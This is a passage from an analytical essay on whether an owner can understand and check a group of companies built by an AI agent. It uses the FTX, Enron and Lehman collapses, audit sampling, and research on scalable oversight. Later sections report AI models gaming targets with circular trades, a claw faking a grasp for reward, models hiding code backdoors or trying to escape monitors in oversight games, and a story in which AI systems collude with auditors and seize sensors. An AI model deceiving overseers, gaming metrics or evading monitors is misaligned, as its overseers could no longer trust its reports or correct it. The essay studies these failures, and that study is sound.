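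The obstetrician seems to have been trying to do what was best for her patient, as a loyal agent would, and nobody suggested that she was working for anyone else. Although the court didn't expect Montgomery to be able to judge obstetrics, it required doctors to tell patients about reasonable alternatives and about any risk that a reasonable person in the patient's position would think significant, except where the information would do serious harm.

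An account of this kind would be much shorter than 9,000 contracts. The owner needed to hear, before the warehouse company signed its eleventh guarantee, that the guarantees were making the company hard to sell. She didn't need to learn how lenders price them. Her agent could have told her this in two sentences, and an accountant could have phoned the lenders to check.

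## What complex corporate groups show about ownership and control

An accountant can phone the owner's lenders only if he has a list of them. John J. Ray III became chief executive of the cryptocurrency group FTX on the day it filed for bankruptcy in November 2022. He had full legal authority over the group and a large team of lawyers, accountants and investigators, but he couldn't get an accurate list of its bank accounts. Sam Bankman-Fried, who had run FTX, had resigned early that morning, and the group had kept few of the records an outsider would need.

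In the well-documented cases of FTX, Enron and Lehman Brothers, people took charge of, or had to answer for, companies they didn't understand. None of the cases involved a loyal AI agent, and dishonesty caused much of the damage in two of them, but they still give some idea of how much control a title gives someone once the people who can explain the holdings have gone.

### FTX without its founder

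Six days into the job, Ray (2022) told a Delaware court in *Declaration of John J. Ray III in Support of Chapter 11 Petitions* that he didn't know exactly how much cash the group held. He estimated $564 million, more than half of it in a single subsidiary. He couldn't produce a complete list of staff, and he had repeatedly failed to reach some people thought to work there. Many of the companies had never held a board meeting. Employees had requested payments in an online chat, where supervisors approved them with emojis. Bankman-Fried often used messaging apps that soon deleted what he wrote, so there was little lasting record of the reasons for decisions.

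Ray, who had more than 40 years of legal and restructuring experience, including work on Enron, wrote that he had never seen "such a complete failure of corporate controls". The group's size doesn't explain the failure, since his preliminary chart shows just over 100 companies, less than twice the number held by the owner in the example.

The missing records also made it unclear what people owned. Ray's team had secured about $740 million of cryptocurrency, but he couldn't say how much belonged to each part of the group, or whether anyone would ever be able to. This mattered because the parts had different owners. About 600 outside investors held a quarter of FTX Trading, which ran the international exchange, but had no stake in Alameda Research, the group's trading firm. Their shares were valid, but nobody could tell them which of the tokens their company owned.

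These investors included endowments and sovereign wealth funds, which could have afforded a thorough investigation. But as far as Ray knew, nobody except the founders owned more than 2% of any part of the group, so each investor would have paid the whole cost of investigating for a small share of the benefit. Hardly anyone was checking the group, which had the separation of ownership and control that Berle and Means described.

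Ray wrote in his first week and expected to correct some of what he said. He also had reason to stress how bad things were when he arrived. His team later recovered enough for a plan that repays most customers the dollar value of their accounts on the day of the bankruptcy. So the holdings could be reconstructed, but it took specialists, a court and a lot of time.

### Enron's directors and the Raptors

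Enron's directors were in a better position than FTX's investors, since they approved many of the deals that went wrong. Enron, an energy company in Houston, went bankrupt in December 2001. Two months later, *Report of Investigation* (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002) reported on about two dozen deals between Enron and partnerships managed by its chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, or one of his staff.

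The most harmful deals involved companies called Raptors. Enron had large investments in other businesses, and its reported profits would fall if those investments lost value. A company can hedge against such losses by paying an outsider to bear them. Enron instead set up the Raptors, funded them mainly with its own shares, and had them promise to cover its losses. Accounting rules allowed Enron to treat such a company as independent if an outside owner controlled it and put in at least 3% of its assets. One of Fastow's partnerships supplied that money.

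A Raptor that holds Enron shares worth $100 million can cover a loss of $60 million. But if the shares have also lost half their value, it has only $50 million, nearly all of which came from Enron. In late 2000 and early 2001, Enron's shares and investments fell together, and two of the Raptors couldn't pay what they owed. Yet income from the Raptors made up more than 80% of the pre-tax profit that Enron reported for the second half of 2000.

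The board authorized three of the four Raptors and an earlier deal of the same type. Powers and colleagues concluded that many directors hadn't understood the economic reason for these deals, their consequences or their risks. But the directors had heard enough to ask questions. According to handwritten notes of a committee meeting in May 2000, the first Raptor "does not transfer economic risk but transfers P&L volatility" (swings in reported profit). A hedge has to transfer risk, so this deal wasn't one. A list of the deal's risks started with "accounting scrutiny".

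The directors set up controls. Two senior officers were supposed to approve every deal with the partnerships, and a board committee reviewed the deals once a year, reportedly for ten to fifteen minutes. Another committee was supposed to check how much Fastow earned from the partnerships. He had made at least $30 million by the time anyone asked him, in October 2001, after press reports about his role.

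Managers also withheld important facts. In May 2000 Fastow told directors that one partnership expected to earn about 18% a year on its investments. Five months later he gave its investors a figure of 51%. The board apparently never heard about the remaining Raptor, or about a rescue in March 2001 in which Enron gave the Raptors contracts for more than $800 million of its own shares. Powers and Troubh still blamed the directors for not looking harder at what they did receive. (Winokur took no part in that judgement because he had chaired the board's finance committee at the time.)

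The owner of the 60 companies is more like these directors than like Enron's shareholders. She has the authority to stop any deal and can ask about all of them, but she gives each one very little time. Her agent wouldn't lie to her as Fastow did, but she could easily approve a proposal in which the agent had plainly described the problems.

Working out the deals afterwards took far more than fifteen minutes. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Enron Schemes Reflect Culture, Report's Author Says*, Powers led 19 lawyers and 13 accountants for three months. If they all worked full time, that is about four person-months per deal. They read more than 430,000 pages and interviewed more than 65 people. In a separate Senate inquiry, the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations issued over 50 subpoenas, and its staff went through more than 350 boxes of documents.

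Even so, Powers and colleagues couldn't explain everything, partly because Fastow and two of his colleagues refused to answer most of their questions. Enron kept the debts of a partnership called Chewco off its books, although Chewco lacked the required 3% of outside money. Anyone acting for Enron had every reason to get this right, and the investigators couldn't tell whether the mistake came from carelessness or self-interest. Enron also wanted to pass investment certificates to a related company, but it routed the sale through one of Fastow's partnerships, which earned $100,000 for holding them very briefly. None of the employees the investigators interviewed could say why Enron hadn't sold the certificates directly.

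### Lehman Brothers and its 209 subsidiaries

Lehman Brothers is a closer match for the owner's problem because self-dealing explains much less of what its collapse cost. The investment bank filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008, and creditors claimed about $1.2 trillion. *The Failure Resolution of Lehman Brothers*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study by Fleming and Sarkar, counts 209 registered subsidiaries in 21 countries. That makes 21,736 pairs of companies that might have owed each other something, compared with 1,770 in the owner's case.

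Ordinary US bankruptcy law covered Lehman's parent company, a special regime covered its US brokerage, and its banks, insurers and foreign companies all had their own rules. The group also had more than 900,000 derivatives contracts, whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. Fleming and Sarkar trace much of the difficulty to the contracts that Lehman had agreed directly with another party instead of through a central clearing house.

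Many small counterparties ended these contracts within weeks, but each contract then had to be valued, and in December 2014, more than six years after the filing, their claims had still not all been settled. Contracts with large institutions took several years just to end. The administrators published a great deal of information, but some of it was incomplete or came out piecemeal, which made it hard to see the whole.

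The first estimate was that Lehman's creditors would get back about 21% of $362 billion in valid claims, a loss of roughly $286 billion. Payments later exceeded that, and the abstract of Fleming and Sarkar's study gives a recovery rate of 28%, below the historical average for comparable firms. Creditors of three derivatives subsidiaries got all their money back, while many who had dealt with other Lehman companies lost heavily. A creditor therefore couldn't tell what a contract was worth without knowing which of the 209 companies had signed it.

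Lehman's managers had deliberately made almost no preparations for bankruptcy, partly because they thought that planning for it would bring it about. In August 2008 they decided against hiring bankruptcy lawyers, and they hired some only five days before the filing. On 14 September they were still considering a six-month wind-down. Fleming and Sarkar cite an estimate from the 2010 report by Anton Valukas, the examiner in the case, that the abrupt filing destroyed up to $75 billion of value. Much of this was money that derivatives counterparties owed Lehman. Others think the derivatives losses were small, because the counterparties had overstated their claims and the court later threw out some of those claims.

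A loyal agent could make the same choice as Lehman's managers for similar reasons. If the owner's lenders found out that she was preparing to run the companies without the agent, they might suspect trouble and charge her more. An agent that wanted to keep her loans cheap might therefore put off making an exit plan indefinitely.

### What complexity cost by itself

A loyal agent wouldn't steal from its owner or hide losses from her, so a fair comparison has to leave those losses out.

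| Group | What dishonesty explains | What could also happen with an honest agent |
|---|---|---|
| FTX | Concealed misuse of customers' money; about $1.6 billion in loans to Bankman-Fried and two colleagues | No accurate list of accounts or staff, if the agent kept poor records |
| Enron | At least $30 million for Fastow; concealment of large losses | Hedges that fail when Enron's own shares fall; a partnership that breaks an accounting rule by mistake |
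| Lehman | Much less of the cost | Years of work to settle contracts; no plan for winding up the group |

FTX is weak evidence about complexity, because Ray's main complaint was that nobody had kept proper records. With good records and honest managers, its companies might have been quite manageable.

Enron is more informative because the Raptors' weakness could have arisen even if somebody had designed them in good faith. The guarantor got poorer at the same time as it had to pay. The owner's warehouse company could have the same weakness if it uses the same software as the companies whose debts it guarantees, because one fault could then ruin the borrowers and the guarantor together. Her agent might see this risk, but it could also underestimate it. The owner would have trouble noticing the mistake, as Enron's directors did, because each guarantee would look sensible when it came up for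 approval.

Only Lehman has a figure close to the cost of complexity without fraud, the estimated $75 billion lost because its bankruptcy filing was so abrupt. Even the full $75 billion would be only about a quarter of the $286 billion that creditors initially stood to lose. They would probably have lost most of the rest under any corporate structure, because Lehman had made bad investments with borrowed money. A single company with 900,000 contracts and no plan for bankruptcy might also have lost as much by filing abruptly. The cases are therefore better evidence of how much harder a failure is to clean up when nobody has prepared for it. They don't show how much an owner loses by not understanding her holdings when her agents are honest and her companies are sound.

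### Living wills

US law now requires large banks to do the planning that Lehman's managers avoided. These banks must file resolution plans, commonly called living wills, that describe how they could go through an orderly bankruptcy if they got into serious trouble (Federal Reserve, 2025). Congress created the requirement in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, in response to the financial crisis.

The Federal Reserve's *Agencies publish resolution plan feedback letters for certain domestic and foreign banking* (2026) reported in May that the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, had found no shortcomings or deficiencies in the plans of the eight largest US banks and 56 foreign ones. The agencies also decided that four of the largest US banks had fixed weaknesses in how their 2023 plans dealt with derivatives, which had taken Lehman's administrators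 so long to sort out.

This was new, because at least some of the eight had fallen short in every earlier round, according to Mondaq's legal analysis *A Lighter Supervisory Touch, But Not A Lower Bar*. The banks had also run exercises to show that they could speed up asset sales, delay less important payments and draw on backup funding. Such exercises are better evidence than a written plan because a bank can fail an exercise.

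It is hard to tell how much of the clean result comes from better plans and how much from gentler regulators. The regulators gave the banks much less detailed direction than before and, according to Mondaq, have fewer supervisory resources. Jonathan Gould, who heads the agency that supervises national banks, doubts that the exercise adds much. He abstained from the vote to release the letters, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Banking agencies publish ‘living will’ feedback* (2026). In June the FDIC proposed to cut planning requirements for big banks (Sanneh, 2026, *FDIC proposes slim resolution plans, lower insurance fees*).

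A plan can pass review even when regulators doubt that it would work. *Fed & FDIC cite 'significant uncertainty' in Amex living will* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that in a later round in September, regulators questioned whether American Express's plan was feasible but found no formal deficiency in it or in the plans of 14 other banks. None of the eight largest US banks has yet had to use its plan in a crisis. When the Swiss bank Credit Suisse, which also had a plan, got into trouble in 2023, the authorities arranged a sale to its rival UBS instead.

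The FDIC has another test that would suit the owner better. It insures banks that it may have to sell within days, so it wants to know how quickly a bank can fill a virtual data room, an online store of documents for potential buyers. ABA Banking Journal's *FDIC updates IDI resolution planning for large banks* (2026) describes the FDIC's plans to test this while dropping requirements for speculative analysis. The owner could run a small version herself by picking one company, switching off her agent's access for a week, and asking an outside accountant to assemble the documents a buyer would need. If he missed the guarantees, she would find out while the agent could still explain them.

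### Adding up the risks

A bank can have every document on file and still not know how much it could lose in total. In the financial crisis, many banks couldn't quickly work out how much all their companies combined would lose if one borrower failed. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, responded in 2013 with principles on risk data, known as BCBS 239. Under these principles, a bank should be able to add up its risks accurately, completely and quickly across the whole group, and answer new questions as they come up, even in a crisis.

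The owner might ask, for example, how much her 60 companies would owe if their shared software stopped working for a month. No single contract contains the answer, so somebody would have to find every company that uses the software, estimate which would miss a loan payment, and follow the guarantees to see who would have to pay next.

The largest banks had until 2016 to comply with the principles, but in a 2023 review the committee found that only a small minority complied fully. These banks have large staffs and regulators who keep asking about their progress, so their failure suggests that the problem is difficult even for people trying to solve it. But it doesn't show that they can't manage their risks at all, because a bank can fall short of one principle and still have a good idea of what it might lose.

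BCBS 239 also shows a weakness in comparing banks with AI agents. Banks struggle with risk data partly because they have bought other banks and inherited computer systems that don't work together. An agent that built all 60 companies could have used one system from the start.

### Groups that work

The collapses of FTX, Enron and Lehman don't show how often complex groups fail, because investigators write long reports about groups that collapse and not about groups that pay their debts. Most large companies have many subsidiaries that few of their shareholders could name, and they operate for decades without a disaster.

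Complexity also protects owners. Even in FTX, Ray found several solvent subsidiaries. One of them, LedgerX, traded derivatives under a licence from a federal regulator, and Bankman-Fried and his co-founder didn't control its digital assets the way they controlled those of the main businesses. Lehman's US brokerage didn't file for bankruptcy with its parent, and Barclays took over its assets a week later with help from emergency Federal Reserve loans, according to Fleming and Sarkar. If either group had been a single company, its creditors might have brought down the healthy parts too.

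Defenders of the ownership view point out that shareholders also do well without understanding any of this. Suppose that any large group has a 1% chance of collapsing each year. Over 20 years, a particular group has about an 18% chance of collapsing. Someone with equal stakes in 500 groups would lose about 18% of them, and growth in the others would normally more than make up for it. The owner of the 60 companies has the same expected loss, but she has an 18% chance of losing everything. Her 60 companies don't spread her risk in the same way, because they guarantee each other's debts and depend on the same agent.

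A diversified shareholder can accept not understanding the companies she owns because the risk is small and spread across many holdings. An owner who cannot understand her own group of companies could also diversify by selling most of them and buying an index fund, but she would first need to find buyers who could understand what they were buying.

### Better records, more companies

An AI agent could avoid most of what Ray complained about at FTX. It could list every account, record who approved each payment, and write down its reasons at the time. Enron's investigators would have needed far fewer interviews if somebody had recorded why the certificates went through Fastow's partnership. A second AI could also read all of this much faster than 32 lawyers and accountants. (The agent's stated reasons may not be its real ones, as Cheong and colleagues point out, but Enron's investigators often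 had no reasons at all.)

The same agent could also build a complex group far faster than any corporate lawyer. Enron made just over 20 deals with Fastow's two main partnerships in two years, or about one a month. The owner's agent signs about 250 contracts a month. At its average of 20 new companies a year, it would take ten and a half years to reach Lehman's total of 209. If it set up one a night, as Meow's advertising suggests people might, it would reach that total in seven months.

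When agents build holdings faster, fewer people learn how the holdings work. Lawyers, accountants and many employees put Enron's deals together, and some of them objected. When Enron bought back a stake in a gas-gathering business in March 2000, its treasurer, Jeffrey McMahon, at first refused to sign. He wrote on the form, "There were no economics run to demonstrate this investment makes sense." The purchase went ahead, but almost two years later Powers and colleagues could read his note and ask him about it. The owner's agent doesn't need a treasurer, so unless the owner asks for another person or an independent AI to work on the deals, no one else involved in them will be able to tell her about their concerns.

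Which difference matters more depends on how easily a newcomer can use the agent's records. Lehman's administrators published plenty of information, but it was still hard to put together. Building quickly does much less harm if the agent's records let an outsider add up the risks, but if they are just a complete set of contracts, building quickly makes them harder to use.

Unlike Fastow, who refused to talk because he had something to hide, a loyal agent would answer questions for as long as it ran. Its owner would be in Ray's position only if the agent's supplier failed or she had lost confidence in the agent's answers. The corporate cases don't show how likely either is.

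### What the title was worth

After Bankman-Fried resigned, he still owned about 75% of FTX Trading and 90% of Alameda, but Ray had told the banks not to take instructions from him. Ray had the authority that went with those shares but at first couldn't find out what it covered. Neither had the kind of effective control that matters to an owner, because Bankman-Fried could no longer change or sell anything, and Ray could change or sell only the parts he had identified.

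The outside shareholders in these groups had even less. In a bankruptcy, shareholders are paid only after creditors, and Lehman's creditors recovered 28% of what it owed them, so nothing was left for its shareholders. They still held valid title to their shares, which entitled them to whatever remained after creditors were paid. Better records wouldn't have changed the outcome much, since most of the money was gone.

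LedgerX is a better test because its value hadn't disappeared. It belonged to the same group as the companies without records, and the same man had controlled them all. But LedgerX had a regulator and its own licence, and it held $303 million in cash that Ray could find within a week, though most of that was restricted. Ray was already hiring an investment bank to value and perhaps sell the regulated subsidiaries. At Alameda and the companies that held FTX's investments, his staff were still going through old cash transactions to work out what there was to sell.

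## Whether reports, audits and other AI systems can replace the owner's understanding

Unlike LedgerX, the owner of the 60 companies has no regulator, but she can hire lawyers and accountants, and use other AI systems, to check her agent's work. If she can reliably learn from their checks whether the work is good, it matters much less that she doesn't understand it. A check can show her this only if its result would be different when something is wrong.

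### What a passed test proves

The agent's monthly report can't change her confidence in it, because a disloyal agent would also write that all was well.

Suppose she is 95% sure that the agent is loyal, and has a test that a loyal agent always passes and a disloyal one fails half the time. For instance, she might arrange for a supplier to offer the agent a secret commission. If the agent turns it down, her confidence rises to

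0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.5) = 97.4%

A disloyal agent would pass five such tests in a row only one time in 32, so after five passes she can be about 99.8% sure her agent is loyal.

This assumes that the tests are independent, so that a disloyal agent that has passed four is as likely to fail the fifth as it was to fail the first. The assumption fails if the agent can recognize a test. If one disloyal agent in five always spots the test and behaves well until it is over, five passes raise her confidence to only 98.8%, and no number of passes will raise it above 99%. She would learn more from checking past behavior, such as by comparing what the agent paid last year with what other suppliers charged, because the agent can't change what it has already done.

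A loyal agent that mistakenly believes its owner wants growth at any risk would still turn down every secret commission. She could be 99.8% sure of its loyalty and still own a warehouse company that has guaranteed $2.2 million of other companies' debts. Somebody has to look at the agent's work to catch honest mistakes.

### Reading a hundred contracts out of ten thousand

The owner has 9,000 contracts, and her agent signs about 250 more each month. Suppose 1% contain the same fault, perhaps a renewal clause that the agent keeps misreading. If a lawyer reads 100 contracts picked at random, the chance that he comes across at least one faulty contract is about 1 − 0.99^100, or just over 63%. Reading 300 would raise the chance to about 95% and take 150 hours at 30 minutes each, which the owner can easily afford.

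If only one contract is faulty but that one could ruin her, the lawyer's sample of 100 has a 1% chance of including it. He would have to read 9,500 contracts to have a 95% chance. Sampling is therefore a very poor way to find a single disastrous contract, though it is a good way to learn the agent's habits.

A clean sample can also leave many faults undetected. If the lawyer finds nothing wrong in 100 contracts, the owner can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 3% are faulty, so nearly 300 could still be bad. This assumes that the lawyer notices every fault in the contracts he reads. *AuditBench*, a test of AI models as auditors of financial statements, notes that human auditors often miss errors despite extensive procedures. If the lawyer notices only half the faults he reads, his chance of catching the renewal clause falls from 63% to 39%.

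He could do better by reading the largest contracts first, as long as the danger shows up in something he can sort by. Each of the warehouse company's eleven guarantees is for $200,000 and looks ordinary. The danger is that one company signed them all, and a random sample of 100 contracts has only about a 1 in 200 chance of including at least two of them. Once somebody thinks of adding up the guarantees by guarantor, a simple program can do it for all 10,000 contracts.

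A second AI could read every contract. *Is AI being asked to solve the wrong problem*, from ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, warns against relying on this. A model that is 99.9% accurate on 10,000 records still gets 10 wrong, and because its errors are essentially random, those 10 could be critical. But a lawyer who read only 100 of the records would leave 9,900 unread, so the owner might reasonably prefer the model.

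### Auditors with the same blind spots

If the model's errors were random, the owner could nearly eliminate them by using a second model to check the first. The expected number of records that both models got wrong would be only 0.01. But the errors may not be random, and both models may get the same contracts wrong.

Suppose that the agent has made 100 mistakes and that each auditor catches 90% of the mistakes it is able to see.

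| Auditors | Mistakes left if their errors are independent | Mistakes left if no auditor can see half of them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| One | 10 | 55 |
| Two | 1 | 50.5 |
| Three | 0.1 | About 50 |

A second and third auditor are still worth hiring if the auditors are independent, but they add almost nothing if all three share a blind spot. The owner would see three favourable audits in either case, so the audits alone would not show whether the auditors had missed the same problem.

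An agent and its auditor could miss the same errors because they run on the same model, or on different models trained on much the same text. They also read the same files, so a false statement there can mislead both. Using a different model for the audit won't help if the error is in the agent's notes about the owner. If the notes wrongly describe her as accepting high risk for growth, an auditor that relies on them will approve the guarantees.

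Some evidence suggests that different models have different weaknesses. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting*, a leaderboard run by a company that sells data for training AI models, reports that even the top model fails tasks that lower-ranked models solve. *CoffeeBench* (2026), a study from the AI company Sakana AI and the Japanese audit firm KPMG AZSA, had six AI agents run a coffee supply chain for 90 simulated days. Under pressure to meet performance targets, GPT-6 Astra devised circular trades that inflated revenue or profit. Whether the trades happened depended on which model ran the rival firm, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused them.

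This result favours hiring an auditor from a different developer, although refusing a circular trade in a simulation is different from finding one in a set of accounts. The result also counts against the ownership view's advice to judge an agent by its results, because an owner who looked only at revenue would have been pleased with the circular trades.

### AI systems that supervise other AI systems

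Suppose the first AI tells the owner the guarantees are fine and the second tells her they are dangerous. She has to choose between two advisers who both know more than she does. Using AI systems to help a weaker judge in this position is called scalable oversight. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes the aim as to reliably supervise AI systems that may be more capable than their evaluators.

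In debate, the best-known method, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge picks the winner. Each side gains by exposing the other's errors, so the judge doesn't have to find them alone. But one side must still be able to find the flaw, and the judge must recognize it when shown it. Researchers have worked in particular on obfuscated arguments, which are so long or tangled that even an honest opponent can't find the mistake.

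Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, propose supervised delegation, which would leave the supervisor with less to oversee. It falls between AI as a tool and AI that pursues goals of its own. A delegate uses its own judgement about how to carry out the tasks its principal gives it, but has no lasting goals outside them. It doesn't act against her explicit instructions even if it thinks it knows better, do her favours outside the task, or stop her from making a series of bad choices. Ngo and Tallinn see these limits as advantages because they keep developers from gradually giving AI full autonomy before anyone understands the risks.

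Users would evaluate the delegate's conduct as it worked, and developers would use these evaluations to train later versions. Users would mark the delegate down for going beyond its task, even when they welcomed the result. This is much easier to judge than long-term consequences, because the owner knows she didn't ask for refrigerated trucks even if she has no idea whether they are a good investment.

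The instruction to "build something lasting" is too broad for supervised delegation because it covers almost anything, including trucks. To benefit from this kind of delegation, the owner would have to give narrower tasks and approve each new line of business separately, and she would then probably own far fewer than 60 companies.

Ngo and Tallinn don't expect human evaluation to be enough in the long run. Experts at chess and Go already have trouble telling an AI's brilliant moves from its blunders. In one experiment, a person rewarded a robotic claw for grasping a ball, and the claw learned to move between the ball and the camera so that it only appeared to grasp the ball. Ngo and Tallinn therefore expect AI systems to do much of the supervising, though they call having one AI system supervise another speculative.

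A simpler tool is a reward model, a program that learns to imitate people's evaluations and can then evaluate far more actions than people could review. But in some experiments, when people stopped adding new evaluations, the AI systems found behaviour that scored well but nobody wanted. This suggests that an owner could hand over most of the evaluation but would have to keep doing some herself.

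### How far a weaker overseer can reach

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to put numbers on how well a weaker AI can oversee a stronger one. They had language models play four games, in each of which an overseer tries to stop another model from getting away with something:

- In Mafia, five villagers discuss and vote to find the one secret killer among them.
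- In Debate, a judge who can't see the source text picks the correct answer after two debaters have argued for three rounds.
- In Backdoor Code, one model hides a fault in a program so that it still passes its original tests, and the overseer inspects the program.
- In Wargames, an AI at an invented company spends five simulated months trying to escape, a monitor tries to stop it, and a third model narrates and decides the outcome.

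The researchers measured general ability by scores from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which model gave the better answer. These scores use the Elo scale from chess, on which a player rated 400 points below their opponent should win about one game in eleven. They used the results of the games to calculate how often oversight would succeed across a 400-point gap in general ability.

| Game | Estimated chance that oversight succeeds |
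|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

Debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a judge, looks much better than the other oversight methods, but its success rate should be compared with the 50% a judge would get by guessing. The chances of successful oversight generally fall further as the capability gap between the AI and its overseer grows.

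These estimates already assume the overseer can use a chain of models, in which a trusted model checks one slightly stronger than itself, which then becomes trusted and checks the next. Every check has to succeed, so five checks that each succeed 90% of the time all succeed only 59% of the time. A longer chain helps most where extra ability improves an overseer more than it improves the model trying to get past it. This was true in every game except Backdoor Code, where smarter models were more likely to write a backdoor that worked but were no better at hiding it.

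Engels and colleagues tested only single links and calculated the rest. They note that real links may depend on each other, so errors could build up or partly cancel. Their overseers also faced models prompted to deceive them. A loyal agent would tell an auditor which contracts it was unsure about, so the 9.4% success rate is far too low a forecast for its owner. The figure is more relevant if she has begun to doubt the agent's loyalty, which is when she most needs an audit to work.

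### A story in which every report is good

In 2021 Paul Christiano wrote a short story about a society that keeps improving its checks but understands less and less of what it is checking. AI systems run factories, invest money and carry out audits. People can no longer judge a factory design or an investment, so they judge by results. The early failures are ordinary ones, such as a financial adviser putting a client's money into a Ponzi scheme, or a factory colluding with its auditors to report an excellent quarter when it had no revenue.

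People fix these problems by penalizing the AI systems whenever a fraud later comes to light, auditing the auditors, and installing more cameras. Each fix works, but the economy keeps getting more complicated, and eventually only machines can design the next fix. When someone reports a danger, ordinary auditors find no problem, while auditors trained to be more sceptical always find one but can't demonstrate it in a way that people would understand. In the end the machines take over the sensors, and every report stays favourable even though the people are dead or powerless.

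The systems in this story aren't loyal in Christiano's sense, because they try to make sure that nothing ever looks wrong to the people checking rather than trying to do what those people want. A loyal agent would try to let its owner know if a favourable report was false, so the story isn't evidence against loyal agents. It isn't Christiano's forecast either. He says that, compared with what he expects, alignment is harder in the story, society handles AI more competently, and the outcome is worse.

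Part of the story could still happen with loyal AI agents. The people in it run out of new checks because designing one requires someone who can imagine what might go wrong. Likewise, the owner's auditors will answer her questions, but she can ask only about dangers that she or they have thought of.

A reader asked Christiano why some inspector AI wouldn't expose the plot and collect the reward. He replied that it would if it could make people understand the danger, but that the plans in the story don't look clearly bad to people even after someone has pointed out every catch. Competing auditors would therefore help the owner only if she, or someone she trusts, could follow their disagreements.

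She could also end up with auditors who rarely complain, even if no one is dishonest. Suppose half of all auditors are cautious and raise a false alarm in 20% of months, while the other half do so in only 2%. If she dismisses each auditor at its first false alarm, about 92% of those left after a year will be the less cautious ones. Her reports would look better every month, and she would think her companies had become safer.

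### Keeping the books for a year

Accounting tests are closer to the owner's situation than Mafia is. The most relevant is AccountingBench, described in Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (2025). Penrose Labs, a New York team, both built and ran the test. It gave leading AI models a year of financial data from one real software company with millions of dollars in revenue, had them close the books month by month, and compared their balances with those of human accountants.

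After the first month, the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of the accountants'. Later in the year they were off by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars. Twelve monthly errors of 1% would have added up to only 12%, so the models seem to have got worse over the year. According to Public Accountant, they sometimes recorded a transaction before understanding the source data and then had trouble correcting it. Once the books contained errors, the models stopped trying to fix them and added more.

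The test covered one company and used models from 2025, so the 15% figure is weak evidence of how far off today's models would be. The pattern is more worrying, because an owner who checked the first month's books carefully would have found them nearly perfect and, under Aghion and Tirole's model, would have had reason to check less often from then on.

Newer models still have trouble closing the books. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested nine of them on 160 tasks, such as reconciling accounts and posting transactions. Accounting experts wrote the tasks and the marking criteria. The best model, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the criteria on average. Over eight attempts at each task, no model got more than 21.5% of the tasks completely right even once, and none got more than 2.6%, about four tasks, completely right all eight times. If an agent succeeds only on some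 attempts, its owner needs a way to recognize which ones.

This was also a company-run study. Mercor, which sells training data, built it with Ramp, which sells finance software, and Mercor has some interest in showing that models need more training data. The top score on the study's leaderboard is now 71.5%, but the leaderboard uses 100 tasks instead of 160, so some of the apparent progress may come from the change of tasks.

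The kinds of mistakes agents make matter as much as their scores. Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp* explains that a model might find a discrepancy early and then omit it from its final journal entry, or contradict it. Such an agent could send the owner a clean report without meaning to hide anything, even though its working papers recorded the discrepancy.

Models also do better on single entries than on whole sets of books. In an April 2026 test by DualEntry, which sells accounting software, the winning model scored 92% on classifying transactions and writing journal entries but 50% on the month-end close (*Claude Opus 4.7 Dethrones GPT-5.4 on Accounting AI Benchmark*, 2026). Mercor (2026) says its benchmark leaves out audit, accounting for several entities, and consolidation (combining the accounts of a group's companies), all of which the owner of sixty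 companies that guarantee each other's loans would need.

*FinBalance* (2026) tested whether ordinary software can make up for some of this. Six models had to turn invoices and other documents into balance sheets, and the best model got 46% of them exactly right. The researchers then ran the figures through a fixed ledger program, which always adds up correctly, and showed the models where the balances differed. With this help, three families of models got 30 to 33 percentage points more of their balance sheets right, but some of the smaller models got 13 to 52 points worse at spotting inconsistencies in the documents. A person might also work on the total until it agrees and overlook an odd invoice.

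The evidence is better for AI that works alongside an accountant. Public Accountant cites a Stanford–MIT study of firms that used AI bookkeeping tools. Their accountants finished the month-end close 7.5 days sooner and kept ledgers with 12% more detail, with no loss of quality. The owner could benefit without learning bookkeeping, because the accountant would do the checking. The accountant would still have to learn how her companies fit together.

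### Bad deals that only a comparison revealed

The owner may be unable to tell from her own deals whether the agent is bargaining well. In Project Deal, Anthropic's experiment with its own models and employees, people didn't notice that the weaker model had got them worse prices. Of the 28 participants who had tried both models, 17 preferred the stronger model's results and 11 preferred the weaker model's. If they had all been guessing, a split at least that uneven would happen about a third of the time. But 28 people are too few to show that nobody can tell, because the true share who would prefer the stronger model's results could be anywhere from about 42% to 76%.

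Anthropic found the difference between the models by comparing prices, which required no knowledge of the items themselves. The stronger model got an average of $3.64 more for the 44 items that both models had sold in separate markets, a gap unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.011). Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices, so stricter instructions might not have helped the people with the weaker model.

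The owner could copy this method by choosing a few dozen contracts at random and having an agent from another developer get its own quotes for them, without telling the first agent which ones she had picked. If the quotes were consistently lower, she would know that she was overpaying, even if she didn't understand the contracts. The method works only for things that somebody else also sells. She can get a second quote for a truck lease, but not for the decision to have one of her companies guarantee another's loan.

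### What she can check without understanding it

Whether she can evaluate her holdings without understanding them therefore depends on what she wants to know about them.

| Question | How she could check the answer | What she has to understand |
|---|---|---|
| Do the books add up? | Run them through an ordinary ledger program | Nothing |
| Is the reported money in the bank? | Ask the banks directly | Nothing, for the accounts on her list |
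| Is she paying too much? | Get rival quotes for a random sample of contracts | Nothing about the goods |
| Could she sell a company without the agent? | Have an outsider assemble the sale documents | Nothing about the business |
| How much could she lose at once? | Have two independent auditors add up the guarantees and shared suppliers | Enough to ask, and to follow a disagreement |
| Is that risk worth taking? | Nobody else can settle this for her | How large the risk is and what she gets for it |
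| Does she want to be in this business? | Nobody else can settle this for her | What the business does and commits her to |

The answers to the first four questions don't depend on her, and outsiders can find them. The question about her total loss is harder because the auditors have to assume how likely the companies are to fail together, and they may share a wrong assumption. She would still know much more after a second opinion than she does now.

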